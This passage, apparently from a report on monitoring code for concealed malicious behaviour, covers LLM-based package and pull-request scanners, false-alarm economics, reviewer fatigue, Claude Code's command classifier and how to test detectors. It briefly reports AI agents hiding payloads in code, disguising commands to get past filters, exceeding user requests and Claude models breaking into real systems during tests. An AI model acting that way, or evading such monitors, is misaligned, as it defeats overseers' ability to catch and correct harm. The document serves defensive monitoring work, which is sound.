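The prompt can matter as much as the model. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them small, on 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages from PyPI, varying the prompt and the randomness of the answers. GPT-4.1 was nearly perfect throughout, but in 51% of the combinations tested, more than half of the flagged packages were harmless. A model that caught all ten malicious packages would have to flag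 at least 11 harmless ones to do as badly, a false positive rate of about 12%. Adding worked examples to the prompt, which often helps with other tasks, made most models flag far too many packages.

### Judging intent

Ryan and colleagues also gave the models 370 packages known to be malicious and asked which of 47 signs of malice each one contained. The models did fairly well on signs visible in the code, such as running a system command, missing 29% of them. They missed 70% of the cases where the code used encoding to obfuscate and 81% of the cases where it suppressed error messages.

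Honest programmers also encode data and suppress errors. A careless programmer might make a program ignore every error because the messages are annoying, and an attacker might write identical code so that a failed payload leaves no trace. Ryan and colleagues attribute many of the missed signs to the need to judge the author's aims, or to missing facts such as the history of the author's account.

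The models also reported signs that were not there, most often for ordinary actions such as downloading a file or running an installation script. These actions are common in both malware and legitimate packages.

### How companies use models to review changes

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, uses a language model to check nearly 10,000 of its own pull requests a week for malicious code. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues at the company, reports that the first version had a false positive rate of more than 10%. Over six months, the engineers reduced the rate to below 0.03% by improving the prompt, collecting better examples and making exceptions for patterns they knew to be safe.

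They give no overall detection rate but report a balanced accuracy above 93.5%, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless changes that pass. Since that share can't exceed 100%, the detection rate must be above 87%. The 0.03% probably comes at least partly from everyday use, because the test set contained only hundreds of changes, too few to measure such a low rate.

*From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes a second stage that Datadog later added. An inexpensive model screens every change, and a stronger one investigates those it flags. The second model can open other files, read earlier commits, and check the contributor's history and any new dependencies. In a test on 690 changes, false alarms fell from 17 to zero and accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.86%. These figures imply that the system missed one malicious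 change both before and after the addition. That fits the design, because the second stage can clear false alarms but can't catch attacks that the first stage missed. The system detected 95.5% of the known malicious packages it was tested on. Neither account names the models.

In one attack, the first stage detected that a pull request added a file whose name contained an encoded command to download and run a program. The second stage confirmed this and also reported that the contributor's account was seven days old and had no followers. A new account is weak evidence by itself, since legitimate contributors can have one too, but it made an innocent explanation for the file name even less likely.

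*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) recommends a similar order for packages, with a fast scanner first and then a language model for the minority it flags. In *AI-assisted vetting of software packages*, the defence company Helsing describes using two layers of models, both set to err on the side of flagging. A security engineer makes the final decision on any package that both layers flag as malicious.

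### What a useful verdict contains

An engineer in that position needs more than a score, because a model could give two packages a high score for the same reason and be right about only one. This could happen with two npm packages from Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' study. Attackers had compromised `ai-sdk-ollama` and hidden a payload in a list of more than 1.3 million numbers, which the package turned into code and ran. The harmless package `@kittycad/lib` contained ordinary code in Base64, and a model flagged it as malicious because of the encoding.

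A score can even rise when a model receives less information. In a third package, the researchers' program could not decode the payload and cut most of it out. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score then rose from 0.3 to 0.9.

By contrast, decoding a fourth package changed the substance of the verdict. DeepSeek V4 Flash called the encoded version "likely a legitimate commercial library". Given the decoded version, it reported that a function named `validateLicense` sent system information and licence credentials to a fixed web address, a claim that a reviewer can check.

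A useful verdict names the hidden action, points to the lines that produce it, and proposes a test that would confirm it. For the earlier program that sent saved logins to someone except when it ran on a build server, such a verdict might read:

- **Action:** the program sends the user's saved logins to an outside server, but not during automated tests.
- **Lines:** the check for `CI`, and the call to `send(read_saved_logins())` below it.
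- **Test:** in a sandbox, save a made-up password and run the program with `CI` unset. Search the outgoing data for the password, then repeat with `CI` set.

The made-up password follows an idea in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025). When agents search software for security flaws, asking a model whether a reported flaw is real produces many false positives. Dolan-Gavitt instead plants a long random string where no outsider should be able to reach it. If the agent can produce the string, the flaw is real, and an ordinary program can check that the strings match.

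A test like this would have exposed both BinaryAudit mistakes, however persuasive the model's explanation was. To check dnsmasq, a reviewer could send it a message whose suspicious field contains a harmless command, such as one that creates an empty file, and see whether the file appears. To check Gemini's claim, the reviewer could enter the same command in place of the time limit, and the server would reject it because it isn't a number.

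Identifying the suspicious lines saves work even before anyone runs a test. Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool for catching backdoors that flags new behaviour in a commit or release and directs the project's maintainers to the code behind it, even when a release changes millions of lines. A maintainer can reject a mistaken claim about ten lines in a few minutes, but with only a high score for a whole release, they would have to read all of it.

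Language models are better at detecting malicious code than at explaining what makes it malicious. Ryan and colleagues scored models on both tasks with F1, which combines precision with the detection rate and has a maximum of 1. With the best settings for each model, the average was 0.91 for deciding whether a package was malicious, 0.75 for naming the kind of malicious behaviour, and 0.52 for naming the specific signs. Across all settings, 92% of answers named at least one real sign, but 74% mixed real signs with false ones and missed other real ones.

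If a test fails, the model may still have flagged the code correctly but given the wrong reason. The payload may also have stayed inactive in the sandbox. The reviewer can ask the model for another explanation.

A successful test can show what the code does but not why the agent wrote it, so the reviewer still has to compare the code's behaviour with the assignment. For example, a tool that synchronises passwords between computers might be meant to send saved logins to another server.

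## What false alarms cost and how they shape a monitor

Reviewers may have to clear thousands of harmless changes before they find one hidden payload. The number depends on the monitor's false positive rate and the base rate of harm, so a monitor that does well in a test can be of little use where harm is rare.

### A million changes, ten of them harmful

Suppose AI agents submit a million code changes to a large company, and 10 of the changes are harmful. A monitor that catches 9 of the 10 and flags 1% of the harmless changes raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only 0.09% of its alarms are genuine. If it caught the same 9 but flagged 0.01% of the harmless changes, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and about 8% of its alarms would be genuine.

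| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision | Review time, at ten minutes an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.09% | 1,670 hours |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 8% | 18 hours |

In general,

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

where p is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. When p is this small, F matters far more than D. If the 1% monitor caught all ten harmful changes instead of nine, its precision would rise only to 0.1%.

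Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless event in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, with a precision of about 2%. Several detectors in published tests had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high for such a network. Axelsson concluded that these systems were limited by their ability to suppress false alarms rather than to recognise attacks.

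The same detector can therefore work well in one setting and poorly in another. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, in *One Detector Fits All*, scanned 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. On an average day their detector found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms, a precision of 53%. Precision was that high partly because about one package in 1,000 was malicious. If malicious packages had been a hundred times rarer, roughly the base rate in the example, precision would have been about 1%.

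### When an alarm is worth raising

Alarms with low precision can still be useful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that a company pays for many false alarms if it acts on every alarm, but gets no benefit from its detector if it ignores them. The company can choose between these policies by comparing the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a missed intrusion.

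Let C be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and q the probability that a particular change is harmful, given the signals in it. Flagging the change wastes C if it is harmless, which has probability 1 − q. Passing it costs M if it is harmful, which has probability q. The monitor should therefore flag the change when

q × M > (1 − q) × C

or, rearranged, when q / (1 − q) is greater than C / M. The left side is the odds that the change is harmful. By Bayes' theorem, those odds equal the likelihood ratio of the signals multiplied by p / (1 − p), the odds before anyone looked. So the rule becomes: flag when

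likelihood ratio > (C / M) × (1 − p) / p

In the example, p is 1 in 100,000. If a review costs $20, the threshold is 2 when a miss costs $1 million and 20 when a miss costs $100,000. In the first case, a change with a likelihood ratio of 2 has about a one in 50,000 chance of being harmful, so reviewing 50,000 such changes would cost $1 million and, on average, prevent one $1 million miss.

The rule applies to each additional alarm, not to the average. Suppose the company's monitor has a strict setting that catches 8 harmful changes and raises 100 false alarms, and a loose one that catches 9 and raises 10,000. Loosening the monitor adds $198,000 in review costs and catches one more harmful change, which is worthwhile if a miss costs $1 million but not if it costs $100,000. The extra alarms have a likelihood ratio of about 10, which lies between the thresholds for those two miss costs. The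 average ratio for all alarms at the loose setting is 90, so a company that looked only at the average would loosen the monitor in both cases.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise harm whenever they see it. If they recognise it half the time, each review prevents half as much damage and the threshold doubles.

The base rate is even less certain. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own agents' coding sessions over five months and found none at the highest severity level, which it reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. If the monitor catches nearly every such case, the true rate is probably below one in 3 million, and the threshold for a $1 million miss would be above 60 instead of 2. Less severe concealment, such as disguising a command to get past a filter, is presumably more common, so a company may need a separate estimate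 for each kind of harm.

In practice, reviewers often run out of time before they have checked every change that the formula marks as worth checking. A company can then rank changes by likelihood ratio and review the highest-ranked ones first. Studies of AI control, a field that looks for ways to use AI models safely even if they are scheming, compare monitors at a fixed budget of alarms for much the same reason.

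### Combining signals

A change often shows several signals. If they are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose contact with a server not mentioned in the assignment is 50 times as common in harmful changes as in harmless ones, and an edit to an unrelated file is 5 times as common. Together they have a ratio of 250, which raises the chance of harm from one in 100,000 to about one in 400.

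Independence here has a precise meaning. Among harmless changes, those that contact an unexpected server must be no more likely than others to edit an unrelated file, and the same must hold among harmful changes. High entropy and encoding fail this test badly, because encoding a long string is one of the main things that raises its entropy. Suppose the signals had these frequencies:

| Signal | Harmful changes | Harmless changes | Ratio |
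|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy string | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| Encoded string | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| Both | 18% | 0.9% | 20 |

The true ratio for the pair is still 20, because a string's high entropy adds no evidence once a reviewer knows the string is encoded. A monitor that multiplied the separate ratios would give a harmless icon stored in Base64 a score of 400, ranking it above the change that contacted an unexpected server and edited an unrelated file, which scored 250.

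The safest way to avoid counting the same evidence more than once is to measure how often the signals occur together in each kind of code. If there are too few examples to measure this, a monitor can group signals that share a cause and use only the strongest in each group. This may discard a little evidence, but it keeps the monitor from treating one Base64 string that triggers five rules as five separate reasons for alarm.

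The same caution applies to verdicts, because two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If two monitors each flag 1% of harmless changes and their mistakes are independent, they will both flag the same harmless change only 0.01% of the time. If they are copies, and one flags 30% of the harmless changes that the other has flagged, that rate rises to 0.3%, or about 3,000 changes in the example instead of 100.

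Multiplying likelihood ratios can also understate the evidence. Unused test files and build scripts that unpack data are each common in legitimate projects, but a build script that runs code from an unused test file, as in xz, is probably much stronger evidence than the product of the two ratios.

Reassuring evidence belongs in the calculation too. If the project's own build tools reproduce an encoded file exactly from readable source, that result might be 100 times as common for harmless files as for harmful ones, a ratio of 0.01. Multiplying this by the ratio of 20 for encoding gives 0.2, which makes the file less suspicious than one with no encoding.

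### How many false alarms people tolerate

On paper, even the 1% monitor is worth having if a miss costs $1 million, because review costs about $200,000 and prevents $9 million in damage, but few programmers would put up with the monitor.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes limits on false positives from tools that search code for bugs without running it. A check that stops a program from compiling must not produce any. Up to 10% of the warnings shown during code review may be false positives. Sadowski chose that figure somewhat arbitrarily, but it seemed to suit developers and matched the limit at other companies.

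Google's 10% is the share of warnings that are false, not the share of harmless code that is flagged, so it corresponds to a precision of 90%. In the example, a monitor that caught 9 harmful changes could reach that precision only if it raised no more than one false alarm in a million changes.

Google also calls a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no useful action after seeing it. This includes true warnings that the developer doesn't understand and excludes mistaken ones that lead the developer to write clearer code. Google had learned how much developers' responses matter from using FindBugs, a tool for Java programs. In 2009 its engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings in a week and filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. Google later showed the warnings during code review, then stopped in 2011, partly because false positives had made developers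 lose confidence in the tool.

Coverity, which sells a similar tool, found that customers began to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its reports were false. A few false reports at the start did the most damage. Customers then dismissed true reports they found confusing, which lowered their trust further. Concealed code makes this worse because a true alarm about a well-hidden payload is likely to be among the most confusing.

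*Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* (O'Callahan, 2017) reports that developers in some fields had come to accept high false positive rates. It quotes a description of a very expensive tool that was worthwhile even though it flagged harmless code apparently at random. We would expect this tolerance from the threshold formula where bugs do serious harm.

PyPI's administrators tolerate far fewer false alarms. According to *Bad Snakes*, a 2023 study that included interviews with them, they considered even a 0.01% false positive rate unacceptable for a malware scanner. A summary of the study by Chainguard, a software security company, explains that a 5% rate would mean inspecting thousands of packages every week. At the same volume, a 0.01% rate would mean inspecting perhaps five or ten. Because that is a small workload, the demand probably reflects how little time the administrators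 had to spare. PyPI had tried a malware scanner in 2020 but dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to Montaruli and colleagues.

A false positive rate alone is a poor guide to workload. Montaruli and colleagues set their detector to a false positive rate of 0.1% for PyPI and 10% for a multinational software company. The company's security team still got fewer false alarms, 1.24 a day compared with PyPI's 2.18, because it monitored only the 1,596 packages the company used.

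Security analysts face many more alerts. At one security centre, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and others gave very different figures. One survey respondent found that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another that 50 in 200 were.

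The analysts called most of these false positives "benign triggers", meaning that a rule had correctly matched the pattern it was written to find, but the cause was innocent. One customer sold a kind of folding table called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so each sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, because a real attack would use the same words.

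Many alarms about agents' code are benign triggers in this sense, including those Sophos saw when coding agents formatted commands the way attackers do. A more accurate encoding detector would still flag every encoded icon. To avoid such alarms, a monitor needs information about the project and the assignment, such as the fact that the agent was asked to add an icon.

### Reviewers who stop looking

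False alarms also affect how people treat the next alarm. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. In 2000 there were no experiments on whether computer security staff got used to false alarms in the same way, so Axelsson relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. He judged that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false.

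Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. Claude Code traditionally asked its user to approve each command that might do damage, and users approved 97% of these requests. In the study, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one request had been replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

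The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for the classifier. Approving a command also takes seconds, while reviewing a code change takes minutes, so the percentages may not apply to code review. The decline over a session is more likely to apply, because reviewers who see one harmless change after another have the same reason to relax.

A decline like that can cancel out the benefit of a monitor's high detection rate. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful changes when they have 109 alarms to check, but only 10% when they have 10,009. Both monitors in the example flag 9 of the 10 harmful changes, but reviewers stop about eight of them with the 0.01% monitor and about one with the 1% monitor. The 1% monitor's $200,000 of review time then prevents roughly $900,000 of damage, instead of the $9 million it would prevent if reviewers recognised all nine.

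Alahmadi and colleagues describe a possible case of this at the American retailer Target. In 2013 a newly installed tool detected malware that attackers were using to steal customers' card details. Target's security centre in Bangalore passed the alarm to its centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest the staff may have been sceptical of the tool. The staff had also disabled a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically, as many security teams do when they fear a false alarm will disrupt the business.

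Even attentive reviewers may be unable to explain why they dismissed an alarm. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. This is a problem if a company uses old verdicts to tune its monitor, because a record marked only "false alarm" doesn't show whether the reviewer checked the code or recognised a familiar pattern.

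A company can keep reviewers alert by planting harmless imitations of harmful changes among the real changes. If the company in the example planted 100 and the 0.01% monitor flagged 90, about half of all alarms would be worth raising instead of 8%, and reviewing them would take 15 more hours. The company would also learn how often its reviewers miss harmful changes. OpenAI's reviewers already get some of this practice. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 conversations in five months set off moderate alerts, and many of those came from the company's own tests. That is around seven alerts a day, few enough for people to examine each one properly.

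### A cheap screen before a costly review

Most companies don't have the resources to review every change carefully, so they run a simpler check first. In the example, suppose a simple program sends a stronger model all 10 harmful changes and 2% of the harmless ones. The stronger model then reads about 20,000 changes instead of a million. If it flags 0.5% of the harmless ones it reads, people see about 100 false alarms, the same number as with the monitor that has a 0.01% false alarm rate.

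In 2026 Anthropic used this design on a much larger scale, while investigating how Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. At ten minutes per transcript, people would have needed 1.5 million hours to read those that passed the first scan, so a model had to review them.

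The first scan looked for something that every attack on an outside system needs, rather than judging whether a transcript looked suspicious. This makes it less likely to discard a real case. A screen for agents' code could similarly flag any change that can contact a server, read credentials, start another program or affect the build. It would flag many legitimate changes too, but the next stage can clear them.

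As in Datadog's system, though, anything the screen discards is lost. Anthropic's earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a set in which Claude also had access, including one of the four incidents. The second search found all four, which is encouraging, but as with the University of Minnesota's patches, four cases are too few to estimate a detection rate. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the second search.

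The stages can also make different kinds of mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measurements of the classifier that now approves commands in place of the user. A fast stage outputs yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks a command, a slower stage reasons about that command before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real risky actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
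|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but also cleared some dangerous actions that the fast stage had caught. On the risky actions, the likelihood ratio of an alarm rose from about 11 to about 208. Whether that improvement justifies the extra misses depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases in which Claude went beyond what a user had asked for. The true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

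In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because an agent could use them to argue for a bad decision. Adding the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the classifier worse at catching risky actions.

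Claude Code can accept more false alarms than a human reviewer could because each one costs little. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and tries another way. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The cost of a false alarm, C in the threshold formula, therefore falls from $20 to perhaps a few cents, which lowers the threshold.

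### Stricter checks for sensitive code

The cost of a miss varies from one part of a program to another, so a single threshold for all changes wastes effort. With a $20 review and a base rate of 1 in 100,000, some illustrative costs give these thresholds:

| What the change affects | Cost of a miss | Flag if the likelihood ratio exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a help page | $10,000 | 200 |
| An ordinary feature | $100,000 | 20 |
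| Customer records | $1 million | 2 |
| Credentials or the release process | $10 million | 0.2 |

A threshold below 1 means a person should review the change even if nothing about it looks suspicious. If 1% of the million changes touch credentials or releases, that comes to 10,000 reviews, as many as the 1% monitor would require. Reviewers can at least see why each of these changes matters, which may help them stay attentive. The base rate is also probably higher in this code, because anyone who wants to steal passwords or spread a payload has to reach it.

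Claude Code follows a similar principle. It lets the agent read files and edit the project's own files without going through the classifier, because people can review and undo those edits. Commands and web requests generally go to the classifier, which by default blocks the agent from searching for credentials, releasing software to customers or changing a project's main branch directly. In a later version, Anthropic added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending a user's code or secrets to an outside party. The classifier also checks whether a change is going somewhere public or private, because an upload that is routine in a private location can be a leak in a public one.

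Sorting changes by folder would be a mistake, though, because most of the xz payload was in two test files, which any such scheme would have put near the bottom of the list. A better rule is to treat any file the release process reads as part of the release, wherever it is stored.

### Asking for a plainer version

A reviewer who cannot follow a change can send it back and ask for a clearer version. This seems like an easy way to handle false alarms, because an honest author loses nothing by writing more clearly, and an AI agent can rewrite a function in seconds.

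The closest evidence on the burden of false alarms comes from Google. Its code review tool gives reviewers a "Please fix" button next to each automated warning, and reviewers usually withhold approval until the author has responded. Google also surveyed developers who had received ready-made fixes for code already in use, and 57% were happy to get one, 41% were neutral, and 2% objected, for instance because it created busywork. Accepting a finished fix is easier than rewriting a difficult function, so the survey probably understates how much people would mind being asked for a rewrite. When an agent does the rewriting, the main burden is the time someone spends checking the new version.

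Code that is complex for a good reason is a harder test. If a reviewer asked for a plainer version of the compensated summation, an obliging agent might return the simple loop, which brings back the rounding error. The reviewer would have made the program worse. A better request is to simplify the code or show what the complexity achieves. For this function, one line is enough:

```python
assert total([0.1] * 10) == 1.0
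```

The compensated version passes this test and the simple loop fails it. The agent could also replace the calculation with `math.fsum(prices)`, which corrects for rounding and also passes. A reviewer can read that call in a moment, and the difficult arithmetic is then in Python's standard library, in code that many other people have already examined.

Sometimes no ordinary test reveals the benefit. This function compares a secret code with a visitor's guess, both stored as bytes:

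```python
def same(secret, guess):
    diff = len(secret) ^ len(guess)
    for a, b in zip(secret, guess):
        diff |= a ^ b
    return diff == 0
```

It gives the same answer as the simpler `secret == guess`, but the plain comparison can stop at the first byte that differs, so an attacker who measures the time it takes may be able to work out the secret one byte at a time. The longer version checks every pair of bytes before it answers. An agent that switched to the plain comparison when asked for simpler code would remove that protection, and every test of the function's answers would still pass. Here too the standard library has a readable replacement, `hmac.compare_digest`, but an agent or reviewer has to know why it is needed.

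Other complex code, such as a program that reads a bank's old file format, has no plainer version, and a reviewer can ask only for the format's specification. A request for plainer code therefore makes little work for an honest author when the difficulty comes from poor style, and considerably more when it comes from the problem. So declining to simplify is weak evidence of concealment if the author gives a reason that others can check, and much stronger evidence if the author also declines to give a reason.

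Asking for plainer code does nothing about a flaw that is already easy to read, such as the line in `postmark-mcp` that copied users' email. It may also prompt a dishonest agent to remove the payload and submit a clean version, as the agent in the July incident could have done after the first complaint. That prevents the immediate harm, but the agent may try again elsewhere. The reviewer should keep the original, run both versions and compare what they do. If the simpler version no longer contacts a server that the original contacted, the agent has changed the code's behavior as well as its style.

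## How to test a detector

To set a sensible threshold, a company has to know its monitor's detection rate and false positive rate. It measures both with tests, and a badly built test can make both measurements wrong.

### Labels for intent

A test needs files with known answers. Nobody can read intent off a file, so researchers use substitutes, each with its own bias.

One substitute is to count a package as malicious if a registry took it down or a security advisory listed it. This leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, so the measured detection rate is probably too high. The labels can also be wrong. For *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, three experts reviewed 7,787 npm package versions that earlier datasets or advisories had listed as malicious, and rejected 1,367 of them (18%). The experts judged only the places in each package that two scanners, GuardDog and OSSGadget,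 had flagged, and the study then tested the same two scanners. If both scanners missed a payload, the experts were more likely to reject the package, which would raise both scanners' measured detection rates.

Of the 6,420 package versions that remained, 80.3% used no evasion technique, so a test on removed packages is mostly a test on unconcealed malware. Two versions of a detector called SAP each caught about 66% of the whole collection but at most 26.6% of the packages with obfuscated strings, and the lower figure is the relevant one for studying concealment.

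Labels can also be circular. *Towards Classifying Benign And Malicious Packages Using Machine Learning* (2025) used running a command such as `curl`, which downloads files, as one ground for labelling a package malicious. A detector that only searches for `curl` will do well on such labels, whatever the packages were meant to do.

Labeling code as harmless also requires assumptions. *MOLOT System Card* (2026) describes a detector whose makers treated the most popular packages as clean two months after their release. The xz backdoor was discovered within two months of its release, but only by luck.

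Researchers can instead plant the harmful code themselves, as in BinaryAudit. They then know exactly which code is harmful, but the test covers only attacks they thought of, and a staged attack can be too conspicuous. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a recording of network traffic in which other researchers had simulated the spread of the Mirai malware. A detector built from 13 neural networks caught 88.2% of the malicious traffic at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A rule that only counted the packets in each ten-second window caught 99.6%, because the staged attack had flooded the network. A real attack would probably be a tiny share of the traffic.

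Testers can also create examples by telling a language model to hide something in its code. The label then shows only what the model was told to do, so testers still have to run the code to confirm that the hidden action works. A model following such an instruction may also write differently from one that hides something without being told to, and there is little evidence on how large the difference is. The detector could also learn to recognize effects of the prompt, such as a few tricks the model repeats. Testers can reduce this risk by generating the harmless examples with the same model and with prompts of similar length and style.

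Some files will remain doubtful. Arp and colleagues hold that researchers must not remove them from the test data, because a detector will encounter such files in practice. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) left out Android apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, about 13% of its source collection, to avoid penalising classifiers designed around a different definition of malware. A tester could score the detector twice, counting the doubtful files first as harmless and then as harmful, and report both results.

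### Matching the harmless examples

A detector can score well by learning any difference between the harmful and harmless files, as the classifiers in the packing study did when they learned to recognise packers. The harmless files should therefore match the harmful ones in language, length, complexity and the tools that produced them.

In many collections, the malicious and harmless files aren't well matched. Zhou and colleagues gathered malicious scripts from a security company and harmless ones from GitHub and popular websites. The malicious scripts averaged 392 kilobytes and the harmless ones 41. This difference doesn't matter for testing a deobfuscator, which is what they built, but a malware detector trained on these files might learn to tell them apart by size.

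Arp and colleagues tested the effect of taking harmless and malicious samples from different sources. They trained a classifier called DREBIN on 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, the classifier caught 84.6%. One of the five features that counted most towards a "harmless" verdict was the address `play.google.com`, so the classifier had partly learned which store an app came from. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless.

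The same team found a less obvious shortcut in a collection of 39,757 code snippets used to train detectors of security flaws. Of 116 arrays with room for exactly 32 characters, 115 were in snippets without a flaw. A neural network trained on the collection caught 81.8% of the flaws at a false positive rate of 2.9%. A much simpler classifier that used only runs of three neighbouring symbols caught 96.3% at the same rate. The network was probably also relying on telltale fragments rather than on what the code did.

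Testers can use a simple classifier to check a test set. If it can separate the harmful files from the harmless ones using only file length and language, the groups don't match. Testers can also delete a suspected shortcut and see whether accuracy falls. Arp and colleagues did this with two systems that identify programmers by their style, using entries to a programming contest. Many contestants had pasted their own template into every entry, including functions they never used. Deleting the unused code from the test files cut both systems' accuracy by 48%. After retraining without it, the loss was only 6% or 7%, so the systems could recognise style but had relied on the templates.

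Matching obfuscated and ordinary files too closely can remove a real signal. If concealment makes code longer, for example, forcing both groups to the same length removes a difference the detector could use. Testers should match only the features that differ because of how they collected the files, not those that concealment itself changes.

### One task, three versions

The most direct way to match examples is to have one author write three solutions to the same task, one plain, one with honest complexity, and one with concealment. The three versions of `total` come close to this, though the backwards spelling hid nothing harmful. The complexity in the second solution should serve a real requirement, such as accuracy or compatibility with an old file format, and a test should confirm that it does. The third solution should do the task equally well and also carry out a hidden action.

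| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Plain and honestly complex | How much does difficulty alone raise the false positive rate? |
| Honestly complex and concealed | Can the detector tell hiding from difficulty? |
| Plain and concealed | Does the detector react to concealed code at all? |

Suppose a detector flags 2% of the plain versions, 30% of the complex ones and 40% of the concealed ones. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 20 when concealed code is compared with plain code, but only 1.3 when it is compared with honestly complex code, so the detector is mostly reacting to complexity. Testers who left out the complex versions would have found only the ratio of 20. If a tenth of a company's harmless code is complex and the rest is plain, the overall false positive rate is 4.8% and the likelihood ratio is about 8.

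Since the versions share a task, testers can also compare scores within each task. A detector that guessed would score the concealed version higher than the complex one about half the time. In a test with 200 tasks, it would do so for 120 or more of them only about once in 350 tests. Testers must keep all versions of a task together, in either the training data or the test data, or the detector may just recognise the task.

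Zhou and colleagues created part of such a set when they obfuscated 2,000 clean scripts. Each before-and-after pair isolates the effect of obfuscation, but their set has no versions that are complex without being obfuscated. Adding a version that does harm openly, as `postmark-mcp` did, would also test whether the detector responds to the harm or to the hiding.

### How many harmless examples

A monitor of agents' code may need a false positive rate of 0.01% or lower, which takes a large test to demonstrate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no alarms on n independent harmless items is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that fits a clean result with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

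(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug trials, where it gives an upper bound on how common a side effect could be when no patient in the trial had it.

| Harmless items, with no alarms | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
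| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single false alarm raises the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to about 4.7/n, so the test would need about 47,000 items to show a rate of at most 0.01%. Even a detector with a true rate of 0.005% has a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm on 30,000 items, so testers should plan for more than that minimum.

The items also have to be independent, so a hundred variants of one function count for little more than one item. The limit applies separately to each kind of code. If only 300 of the 30,000 items involve encryption, a test with no false alarms shows only that the false-alarm rate for such code is below 1%. The test needs far fewer harmful examples, because nobody expects a miss rate of 0.01%. A detector that catches all 100 harmful items has a miss rate of at most about 3%, by the same rule.

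Harmless test items are easiest to get from everyday work. When Montaruli and colleagues ran their detector live on PyPI, its false positive rate was about 0.09%, close to the 0.1% they had set. A live test like this can't measure the detection rate, though, because nobody examines the packages that pass.

### Ten common mistakes

Arp and colleagues identified ten mistakes that recur when researchers apply machine learning to security:

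| Mistake | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Avoid mixing incompatible sources, and state the data's limits |
| Inaccurate labels | Check a sample by hand, and keep doubtful files in the test |
| Using information unavailable in practice | Set test data aside early, and respect dates |
| Learning irrelevant differences | Find out which features the detector relies on |
| Tuning on the test data | Choose thresholds on a separate set |
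| No suitable comparison | Try simple methods too |
| Unsuitable measures | Choose measures that reflect practical use |
| Ignoring the base rate | Report precision, and discuss false alarms in relation to the base rate |
| Testing only in the laboratory | Test in realistic conditions, ideally in real use |
| Ignoring attacks on the detector | Assume an attacker who adapts to it |

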